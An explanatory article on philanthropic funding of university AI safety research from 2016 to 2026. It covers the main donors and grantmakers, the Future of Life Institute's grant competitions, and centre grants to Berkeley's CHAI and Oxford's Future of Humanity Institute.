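# Philanthropic grants to university AI safety labs and their recipients, 2016 to 2026

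## What counts as a philanthropic grant to a university safety group

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, from doing serious harm. Companies and independent non-profits do a good deal of this work. Professors and their students do some too, and since 2015 a small number of private donors have paid for much of the research at universities. Their grants differ widely in size. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in the field, recommended $5,555,550 for a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations for donors, lists $5,000 for a Vanderbilt University group on formal epistemology and AI safety.

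A grant is philanthropic when a private person or a foundation gives money and gets no product, patent or shares in return. University groups often combine such grants with other funding. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the Berkeley centre, already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. He also had about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which does not count because it is government money.

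### The donors

The largest sums come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It investigates possible grants and recommends them, mostly for Good Ventures to fund.

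Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the announcement, it reported that it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give over $4 billion across all causes, and that other donors had added over $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Not much of this outside money seems to have gone to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Major-Gift Fundraising*, reported that it totalled more than $300 million over two years and went mostly to global health. An AI safety grant that Open Philanthropy recommended before the renaming was therefore very probably funded by Moskovitz and Tuna. This is less certain for later grants, because Coefficient Giving has turned its programme areas into funds that several donors can join.

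Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, the internet telephone company he co-founded after the file-sharing service Kazaa (Fortune, 2020). He also invests in start-ups and was once a director of the AI company DeepMind, according to SCAI's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*. SFF is his main channel for grants. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires, buys and pays on behalf of university research groups. BERI's own money came from Tallinn. A few others have funded grants through SFF, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2020 and 2021. Many of the 2026 rows in SFF's grant table name both Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose fortunes fund the field's two main grantmakers.

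The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn also co-founded, makes grants with money from other donors. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, announced the gift that started its grants. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a far larger gift in 2021. FLI's *Finances* page describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and partly an endowment, and reports more than 1,800 other donations. *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks non-profits, values Buterin's gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency.

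### How a grant travels

Four parties handle a typical grant. A grantmaker evaluates a proposal and recommends an amount, and a foundation, fund or individual donor pays it. The university or its fundraising foundation receives the money. A principal investigator, the academic who leads the project and is responsible for it, spends the money on doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, staff and computing.

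Open Philanthropy reports that it "recommended" $863,143 to Princeton University for a project led by Arvind Narayanan to build a test of how well AI systems can do AI research. That description identifies the recommender, the payee and the principal investigator, but not who paid. In an entry on a lead-poisoning fund, Open Philanthropy writes that Good Ventures "made a grant". Recommending a grant and making one are different roles, so a list of Open Philanthropy's recommendations is strictly a list of advice.

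A grant to one university can also benefit others. The Berkeley grant went to a single payee, but Russell had seven co-investigators and collaborators: three at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. The principal investigator also can't always spend the whole sum, because universities commonly keep part of a grant as overhead, a charge for buildings and administration. SFF's entry for a $4 million grant in 2024 to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, expressly allows for overhead.

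The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and runs the S-Process, a method for turning several evaluators' judgements into grant amounts, and then a donor pays. Some gifts pass through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor directs money to other charities. SFF keeps one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page also introduces an Initiative Committee that picks recipients without requiring applications, and Mila received its $4 million this way.

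### Two ways of counting

SFF's table has separate columns for the organisation a grant is meant to help and the charity that receives the money. For most university groups, the two columns match. Where they differ, the total for universities depends on which column is used.

A direct university grant is one whose legal payee is a university or its foundation. The definition includes foundations because many gifts to universities never name the university as payee. SFF's table, for example, lists $779,000 to the UC Berkeley Foundation for Russell's centre in 2020, $1 million to a charity called Cambridge in America for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge in 2021, and $311,000 to the University of Oxford Development Trust Fund for an AI governance programme in 2025. All three are direct grants because the recipients exist to take in money for their universities.

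A university-linked grant is either a direct university grant, which is paid to the university itself, or a grant paid to another charity for a named university group. The university-linked count is wider than the direct count because it is based on who does the research rather than who receives the money.

The total for the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago depends on whether grants paid to another organisation are counted. In the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $380,000 from Tallinn for XLab, with the university as payee. In 2026 it listed $329,000, of which $19,000 came from Tallinn and $310,000 from Moskovitz. The organisation column still reads University of Chicago, but the payee was BERI. XLab therefore received $709,000 in university-linked grants from this source, of which only the $380,000 from 2023 was paid directly to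 the university. Someone who searched only for payments to universities would find a little over half the money and would probably conclude that the donors had lost interest.

The wider count includes money held at BERI for university groups, which they can spend only through BERI and which may not appear in the university's accounts. The direct count is therefore the right one for questions about what universities themselves received.

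### Hard cases

Mila is an institute with close ties to the Université de Montréal and McGill University, and many of its researchers are professors there. Its grants fall outside the direct count because it is a separate legal entity and SFF names Mila itself as payee. They fit the wider count only on a generous reading, since the "other charity" and the university group are the same body here. SFF's $4 million to Mila in 2024 exceeds all the payments to universities that its table lists for that year, on any subject, which add up to about $3.1 million. Any university-linked total for 2024 should therefore be given both with and without Mila.

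The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a research centre within the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studying how governments and companies should manage AI. In 2021 its head, Allan Dafoe, took a senior post at DeepMind. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) explain in *July 2021*, a payout report of the grantmaking Long-Term Future Fund, that the new job prevented him from leading the centre as part of the university. GovAI therefore became a non-profit outside the university. Some researchers stayed at Oxford in a new group under Ben Garfinkel, who was also to lead the non-profit jointly with Dafoe.

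The start-up budget of $257,000 covered legal costs, the first two hires and three months of one organiser's salary. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $177,000 and another funder paid the remaining $80,000. Bergal and colleagues expected some loss of the academic prestige that had helped the centre recruit, and hoped its reputation would make up for it.

SFF's entries for GovAI show what the move did to the count:

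| SFF round | Amount | Receiving charity | University-linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $270,000 | BERI | Yes |
| 2021, second half | $591,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism | No |
| 2023, first half | $116,000 | Effective Ventures Foundation | No |
| 2023, second half | $5,000 | Effective Ventures Foundation | No |
| 2025 | $60,000, plus up to $696,000 in matching money | GovAI | No |
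| 2026 | $552,000, plus up to $274,000 in matching money | GovAI | No |

None of these is a direct university grant, not even the one made while GovAI was still part of Oxford. From the second half of 2021, the centre is also excluded from the wider count, although its field of research stayed the same. Open Philanthropy likewise lists a grant of $2,537,600 under GovAI's own name. The rule is right to exclude these sums, since a non-profit with ties to universities is still a non-profit. But this means the university share can fall because researchers have left universities and kept their donors, rather than because donors have turned away from academic work.

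Some grants to universities fund policy centres rather than technical safety research. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a commercial profile and not a strong source, reports repeated gifts to Georgetown University for its Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both counts include this money because Georgetown is the payee, but a total for technical safety research would have to exclude it because the centre analyses policy. Other grants are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555, about $5.4 million, over four years for a programme at Oxford in "technical AI governance", with support for postgraduates. The name suggests that the programme covers both technical and policy work.

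University grants with no connection to AI do not count. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy fund a great deal of biology and medicine, so a search of their records for "university" also brings up unrelated grants. Good Ventures lists $2.5 million for research on in vitro fertilisation at the University of New South Wales, and Open Philanthropy describes $50,000 to the Yale School of Medicine for tests of a sepsis treatment. Open Philanthropy's grant of $133,402 to the University of California, Santa Barbara, could count because it was for a database of how people use language models.

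Open Philanthropy's grants are fairly easy to sort because it files each one under a focus area, and one of these is "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". SFF's are harder because nearly all its entries give the purpose as general support of the group, so the reader has to know what the group does. A $30,000 grant in 2020 that paid for one person's degree in mental health at Johns Hopkins clearly doesn't count. A $400,000 gift in 2024 for Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford on the economics of very advanced AI is less clear. Whether it counts depends on how broadly one defines safety, so two careful people could get different totals from the same table.

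Neither count includes grants to individuals, even those that support research in well-known university groups. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, gave $150,000 to Nick Hay to work as a visiting scholar at Russell's centre, and $85,530 to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a doctoral student in Krueger's group at Cambridge. Including these grants could also count some money twice. Bergal and colleagues note that their fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, whose table already lists that sum.

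### What the public records omit

No funder publishes every grant. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* says it withholds some because publicity can endanger grantees in some countries, help the opponents of grantees who work on contentious political questions, or go against a grantee's wish for privacy. Since 2023, Open Philanthropy has also left most individuals' names off its grant pages. The process page describes the unpublished grants as few, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the current databases include "the vast majority" of grants. Neither page gives a number or a dollar amount, and even a few missing grants could matter a good deal if they were large.

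The Long-Term Future Fund made public reports optional for its grantees in 2021. Its parent platform, EA Funds, later opened a database that covers only public grants.

Donors can stay anonymous even when the recipient is named. On its *Custom grant portfolios* page, Coefficient Giving mentions an unnamed private donor who chooses AI safety grants one at a time with its advice. An unnamed funder also gave $80,000 toward GovAI's launch. Gifts like these may make the field look more dependent on its two or three famous donors than it is, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

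Coefficient Giving usually publishes an entry within a few months of making a grant, but sometimes waits for the grantee's own announcement, so a total for the most recent year is nearly always too low. Some entries also combine several similar grants. Until the middle of 2025, most grants also got a page with a short summary of the work. Newer ones may have only a line in the database, so it can be hard to find out what a professor intends to do with a grant made in 2026.

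The amount or payee published for a grant can change. Bergal and colleagues first reported $572,000 for a forecasting tournament run by Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania and two co-organisers, then cut the figure to $200,000 because another donor had covered the remaining $372,000. The research went ahead on the same budget, so anyone who copied the first figure credits the wrong funder with most of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) assigned $101,000 to a language-research group at the University of Toronto, but SFF's main table now lists half of that sum under the University of Michigan.

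Some recommendations never become payments. SFF warns in the same announcement that Tallinn may not complete grants that prove too difficult or slow to arrange. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund listed $10,000 for Dan Hendrycks to run a competition for measures of wellbeing, and a year later it noted that he had not taken the money. Matching pledges are the bigger problem, because Tallinn pays them only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. They made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025. The Toronto group had to raise $51,000 from others by the end of September 2026 to receive the same amount from Tallinn. GovAI had accepted a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it needed about $2.8 million in other gifts to receive its full $696,000. SFF's table marks such pledges with a small symbol, but the column's total doesn't separate them from unconditional grants.

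SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists amounts that its evaluators favoured beyond what Tallinn was providing. These entries look much like grants, but they are suggestions to other donors and have no funder.

Grant lists can also miss money that donors give outside the recommendation process. In its account of the second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund mentions that Tallinn chose to give the Massachusetts Institute of Technology more than the evaluators had recommended. The main table has one entry for that university in the round, $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group, and does not show how much of Tallinn's extra money it includes, if any. The table can be checked against Tallinn's yearly accounts of his giving, which accompany *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*. For Moskovitz and Tuna, the second record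 is Good Ventures' database, but it repeats the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so adding the two lists together would count the same dollars twice.

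## Research competitions run by the Future of Life Institute

In a research competition, a funder publishes an open call, asks outside reviewers to compare the proposals and chooses many winners at once. The awards are usually modest because the winners share a fixed sum. Government science agencies give out much of their money this way, and FLI modelled its procedure on theirs. The usual alternative in AI safety is a grant that a foundation's staff work out with one professor. A competition takes applicants more time, but people the funder has never met can win.

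### The 2015 round

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then gave the institute $10 million for research. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI opened its call on 22 January, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. The computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* reported that FLI planned to award $6 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000.

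About 300 researchers applied, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts their combined requests at $105 million. FLI chose 37 of them, about one in eight, with the help of 16 reviewers. The awards totaled about a sixteenth of the money requested.

Open Philanthropy followed the judging closely because it was considering adding money, and it went on to contribute $1,186,000. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff expected good proposals to go unfunded, and that Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million. His gift also required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years, so FLI could hardly fund one-year projects without leaving some of the money for later years unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such rule. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, in some cases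 by spreading them over more years.

The judging had two stages. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 of the first-stage proposals. Ten of them advanced to the second stage, and four of those won. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the ten would probably have failed at the first stage without him. If so, about a tenth of the awards depended on his support.

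FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. It also limited overhead to 15%, and some applicants didn't know whether they should negotiate this with their universities. Several strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets and long proposals had deterred them, and that this might partly explain why few winners worked on deep learning, which was already at the forefront of AI research.

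The awards do look as if applicants took the hint about budgets. Of the 32 project awards, ten were below $100,000, and three of those were above $98,000. The median was about $130,000. The smallest was $20,000 and the largest was Russell's, at $342,727. FLI also made four awards for conferences and education, and one much larger award for a research centre at Oxford. These were the largest awards to people at universities:

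| Recipient | University | Amount | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford | $1,500,000 | A centre for AI strategy and policy, joint with Cambridge |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | $342,727 | Learning what people want by observing them |
| Francesca Rossi | Padova | $275,000 | Ethical limits on group decisions |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | $255,160 | Detecting when an AI system is failing |
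| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | $250,000 | Reasoning about uncertainty with guaranteed accuracy |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | $227,212 | Inferring values from imperfect human choices |
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke | $200,000 | Building moral judgement into AI |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | $200,000 | Acting safely in unforeseen conditions |
| David Parkes | Harvard | $200,000 | Designing incentives for AI systems |
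| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Proving that AI-controlled machines behave correctly |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Making AI systems explain their decisions |
| Daniel Weld | Washington | $200,000 | Ethical limits on automated planning |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | $200,000 | Threats from AI to financial markets |

Some of the smaller awards went to law and social science. Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons, and Peter Asaro at the New School received $116,974 to work on legal liability for the actions of machines. Moshe Vardi at Rice University received $69,000 for a summit on automation and jobs.

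The 37 awards add up to $6.70 million. The Future of Life Institute gives a total of $7.1 million in its annual reports and $6.5 million on its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page, without explaining the difference. People at universities won 29 of the awards, worth $5.76 million, or 86% of the listed total. This share probably slightly overstates direct grants to universities, because the list gives each winner's affiliation, not the payee. For example, Wendell Wallach's $180,000 is listed under Yale, but according to the project description, the organiser of the workshops is the Hastings Center, an independent bioethics institute. Jacob Steinhardt's $88,050 is listed under Stanford, but it was for a summer programme run by a non-profit. If these two awards are not counted as university grants, the university share is 82%.

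Funders and applicants often knew each other. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI administer the round, was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and an Open Philanthropy staff member who took part in its decision had also worked there. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties but was happy with the panel's decisions, which it thought had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety.

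### What the 2015 money produced

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the winners wrote 43 peer-reviewed papers. Bostrom's award supported work by Stuart Armstrong, with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, on training an AI system so that it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions by its operators. Evans and his co-authors found a way to infer people's preferences from choices distorted by ignorance or inconsistency. Brian Ziebart's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago, which had received $134,247, published a method for making predictions from unrepresentative data.

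Ziebart's subject matters for safety because AI systems are often used in conditions unlike those they were trained on. It is also a standard problem in statistics, which many people would study without a safety grant. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about projects that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It named no examples, and an outsider probably couldn't identify them from a list of papers.

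The low cost of the projects also surprised Open Philanthropy. Many ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. An award of that size could add to the work of a professor's group but could hardly redirect it. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, it judged that six of these were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the contribution had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth his time.

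The round may also have influenced government funders. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, contacted Russell partly because of an open letter on AI safety that FLI had published. Russell argued for including language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the competition itself had any influence.

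### The 2018 round

FLI used part of Musk's remaining money for a second, smaller competition. Its call, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), covered only research relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. FLI chose this focus because most of the many new groups and funders that had entered the field since 2015 dealt with nearer-term problems. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $100,000, mainly to run a call for technical safety research.

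Applicants first sent a summary of 200 to 500 words. A panel invited some of them to write full proposals of 5 to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and another panel ranked them. FLI then recommended which grants a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation should make. It expected to award $50,000 to $400,000 per project and kept the 15% limit on overhead.

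The call also warned against "fishing for money", meaning presenting an existing research programme as safety work. FLI promised not to fund such proposals, or to renew one that got through by mistake. A committee would review every multi-year grant annually and could end, cut or increase it. This gave FLI some protection against relabelled work, but Open Philanthropy had concluded from the 2015 round, which FLI had paid out as a series of one-year grants, that real multi-year grants would make it easier for professors to plan and hire.

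Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, announced ten winners, all of them at universities or colleges:

| Recipient | University | Amount | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Yale | $276,000 | Governance of advanced AI |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | $276,000 | Mathematical theory of controlling a superintelligent system |
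| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $250,000 | Learning the preferences of different people |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | $225,000 | Breaking hard reasoning into small tasks |
| The Anh Han | Teesside | $224,747 | Incentives for safety in a race to build AI |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Cambridge | $220,000 | Measuring how general an AI system is |
| Peter Stone | Texas | $200,000 | Teaching morality to AI systems that work in teams |
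| Josh Tenenbaum | MIT | $150,000 | How people cooperate |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | $100,000 | Learning goals where several agents interact |
| James Miller | Smith College | $78,289 | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists |

The awards totaled $2.0 million, with a median of about $222,000. That was well above the median project award of 2015, so the second round gave fewer people more money each. Conn doesn't report how many people applied, so the odds of winning in the two rounds can't be compared.

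Learning human preferences was a topic in both rounds. Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes two projects, Sadigh's and Ermon's, that infer goals from people's choices or behaviour, much as Russell and Evans had proposed in 2015. Autonomous weapons, legal liability and the future of work were topics in 2015 but not in 2018. Interaction between several agents became much more prominent. Stone and Tenenbaum both studied how agents can cooperate without agreeing on a plan beforehand, and Han used game theory to model developers who are tempted to neglect safety to win a race. Dafoe's award was an early grant to the programme that became GovAI.

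After subtracting Open Philanthropy's contribution to the first round, the two lists of awards account for about $7.5 million of Musk's $10 million.

### After Buterin's gift

Both competitions depended on Elon Musk's pledge, and the 2015 competition also depended on his timetable. Vitalik Buterin's unconditional gift in 2021 ended that dependence. By InfluenceWatch's valuation, it was about 67 times the size of Musk's, though a large gift of cryptocurrency may sell for less than its price on the day it arrives. FLI can now choose which subjects to fund, and it has set aside part of the money as an endowment so that it can keep funding them. In 2015, Open Philanthropy described FLI as an all-volunteer organisation. FLI now reports more than 35 full-time staff and also funds fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

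The clearest later example of FLI funding university researchers through a competition is a 2024 round on hardware safeguards, which are features of AI chips, or of the equipment around them, that would let someone check or limit how the chips are used. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organised the round, and FLI and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Recursion, contributed money. The University of Southern California received $512,000, more than any project award in FLI's own two competitions. Oregon State University received $271,000, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst together received $233,000, and Mila received $29,000.

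These awards come to $1.05 million, or $1.02 million without Mila, and Borgeson provided some of the money. The total is about half of what FLI awarded in the 2018 round, though FLI had become far richer since then. FLI has continued to issue calls, including Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI, which closed in February 2025. The name suggests public engagement more than laboratory research, and a call is not yet an award, so it adds nothing to the university total for 2025 or 2026.

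### Which of the 2015 winners stayed

Open Philanthropy supported the 2015 round largely to help a new academic field grow, so the winners' later careers are at least as interesting as their papers. At least eight of the 29 winners at universities did further safety work.

Russell founded his Berkeley centre the following year. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, names two other winners among Russell's collaborators: Wellman, and Bart Selman of Cornell, whose $24,950 award was the smallest to anyone at a university. Ermon and Evans won again in 2018. Evans's second project tested an approach that Paul Christiano, another 2015 winner, had devised for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. Steinhardt was advising Open Philanthropy on AI safety by 2017. Liang received Open Philanthropy grants in 2017 and 2021, the second worth $1.5 million over three years,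 according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*.

Eight is a minimum, and for most of them the evidence covers only a short period. It ends in 2016 for Selman and Wellman and in 2018 for Ermon. The other 21 may well have continued with government or company money, or with no special funding, which grant lists from AI safety donors would not show. Tracing them properly would require reading a decade of their publications and deciding which count as safety research, which would raise the same difficulty as Ziebart's case.

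Recipients who stayed in the field did not necessarily join it because of the award. Russell was already arguing publicly for safety research in 2015. Open Philanthropy thought that eight of the 37 awards had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, and that these recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. Mainstream computer scientists who took up safety because of the competition and kept at it would be stronger evidence of its influence. Liang may be one, but his later grants don't show what he would have worked on without the first.

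## Grants that start or sustain a university centre

A centre grant pays for a research organisation inside a university, with several faculty members and plans that extend beyond any one project. Most of FLI's awards paid for one professor's project, but Bostrom's $1.5 million award in 2015 was a centre grant, even though it was made through a competition. The larger centre grants have come from Open Philanthropy, which discussed its first with the professor who would run the centre.

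A project grant can pay for a professor's doctoral students and computers for a few years. A centre grant also gives the work a name by which students and other donors can find it. It can pay for administrators and research staff whom no single project needs full time. It brings several professors into one subject at the same time, so a new student has more than one possible supervisor. The donor takes a larger risk, because a centre needs money every year and good relations with the university that houses it.

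### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI planned to study how an AI system could learn what people value. Possible topics included inferring values from text and video, writing goals that depend on loosely defined words such as "health", and allowing for people's inconsistency.

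Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to build the field of AI safety. It expected a centre to help researchers learn about the field and perhaps move into it, and to let those already working in it spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety as a normal part of AI research. Its staff were studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. This is fairly weak evidence, since unsuccessful efforts may have included them just as often.

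The other reason was Russell, who had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

His collaborators at Berkeley were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Joseph Halpern joined Selman at Cornell, and Satinder Singh Baveja joined Wellman at Michigan. All seven already had university posts, so the grant brought them into the subject without creating new jobs for them. This made the centre cheaper to start and safer for its members, but they also had other research to do.

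Russell estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.11 million a year, which would cover 56% to 74% of the first year's budget but 16% of the later one. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to give a substantial amount soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those grants was strong and a decision was many months away, so Open Philanthropy didn't wait. Even with the full $10 million, the two grants together would have supplied less than a third of the $7 million a year.

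Russell's existing grants were mostly committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. The donor's influence is therefore easier to see here than in most of the 2015 competition awards. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, some of the research would probably still have happened, but the centre very likely would not have opened when it did.

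### The 2016 forecast

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with written predictions so that it could check its own judgement later. For this grant, it recorded a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

It isn't clear whether the forecast came true, because Open Philanthropy gave no result when it described its later grants to CHAI. The condition about reputation was easy to meet, since one favourable adviser was enough. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support in 2021, which suggests that its advisers did think well of the centre, but this was more than two years after the forecast fell due.

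The spending condition looks more doubtful. Spread evenly, the launch grant would have left CHAI almost $900,000 a year short of $2 million. The Leverhulme Trust added about $150,000 a year, and little of Russell's other funding was available. If CHAI had instead spent the launch grant at $2 million a year, the money would have run out by about the middle of 2019. Open Philanthropy added only $200,000 to its direct support that year and did not renew the main grant until 2021. So either CHAI had found other donors by 2018 or it was spending less than $2 million a year. Its 2018 accounts would settle the question.

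### The renewal and its end

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* dates the $200,000 supplement to November 2019. CHAI planned to spend it over two years on research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. A project grant could have paid for the same work, but once a centre exists, a donor can add a small sum like this without setting up anything new.

The renewal came in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The five-year grant was meant to expand CHAI's research and student training. Open Philanthropy now lists it at $11,955,246, or about $2.39 million a year. This was more than twice the annual rate of the launch grant, but only about a third of the $7 million a year Russell had once hoped to spend.

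The three direct grants add up to $17,710,796. Open Philanthropy also paid for interns and a computing cluster at CHAI through BERI.

Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the 2021 renewal in April 2024 without giving the earlier figure. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total support at just over $17.1 million in June 2022. If that total covers the same three grants, the update added no more than about $611,000. A donor can evidently increase a centre's funding without creating a new entry, so a count of new grants alone would miss the increase.

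The five-year renewal ended around January 2026, and it is unclear what replaced it. CHAI may have money left, or Coefficient Giving may have extended the old grant or made a new one that it hasn't published yet, so the lack of a published entry is weak evidence that support has stopped.

A centre makes commitments that outlast even a five-year grant, which is long for research. A doctoral student who joined CHAI in 2023 would probably still have been there when the renewal ended. The more students and staff a centre takes on, the more it depends on the next renewal, and few other donors could replace $2.39 million a year.

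### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent. Bostrom had founded it in 2005, for an initial three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. James Martin funded its launch through the Oxford school that bears his name. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, and that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Sandberg, who worked there, warns that his history is not unbiased.

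The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of £1,620,452, then worth $1,995,425, partly to free it from this problem. FHI planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves of about £327,000 and hire junior staff with the rest. Having a year's spending in reserve would let it offer jobs before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded and keep paying researchers between grants, which project grants rarely allow because they pay only for the project.

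Open Philanthropy also had doubts. It thought a substantial part of FHI's most influential work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding. He gave junior researchers fairly little guidance, so extra money might add people without adding much of what had made the institute valuable. The same could happen at any centre that a donor supports because of one person.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger package of up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI, biological risks and "macrostrategy", FHI's term for broad questions about how to improve the long-term future. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, the biosecurity team and the AI governance group that later became GovAI. Some of the money was conditional on successful hiring, and Open Philanthropy eventually committed $12,250,810, well short of the maximum.

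Sandberg describes the donation as the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI grew to around 40 staff before the pandemic but left a large part of the grant unspent. The faculty, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring, and from 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. Sandberg reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

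Open Philanthropy kept supporting the institute during the freeze. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* records a $400,000 grant in November 2021, made through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Such a charity can pay for administration but can't appoint researchers to a university.

The AI governance group, by then FHI's largest team, left in the same year. Bergal and colleagues attributed its departure to Dafoe's new job at DeepMind, while Sandberg blames the restrictions that the faculty's administrators imposed. Both reasons may have mattered. Open Philanthropy continued to support the group outside the university. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* records two grants to GovAI totalling $2,995,207.

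In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from FHI's side. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a short statement in which Oxford thanked the researchers for an important contribution and gave no reason for the closure. Sandberg also criticises the institute, which he thinks put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and partly failed to replace its informal structure as it grew.

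CHAI was less exposed to this kind of trouble because its senior researchers were professors in their own departments and would have kept their jobs if the centre had failed. FHI offered new staff contracts of two or three years, which let it take chances on unusual people but also let the faculty end the institute by not renewing those contracts. A university decides whether to fill a post even when a donor offers to pay for it, and Sandberg adds that senior appointments at FHI from disciplines outside philosophy were nearly impossible.

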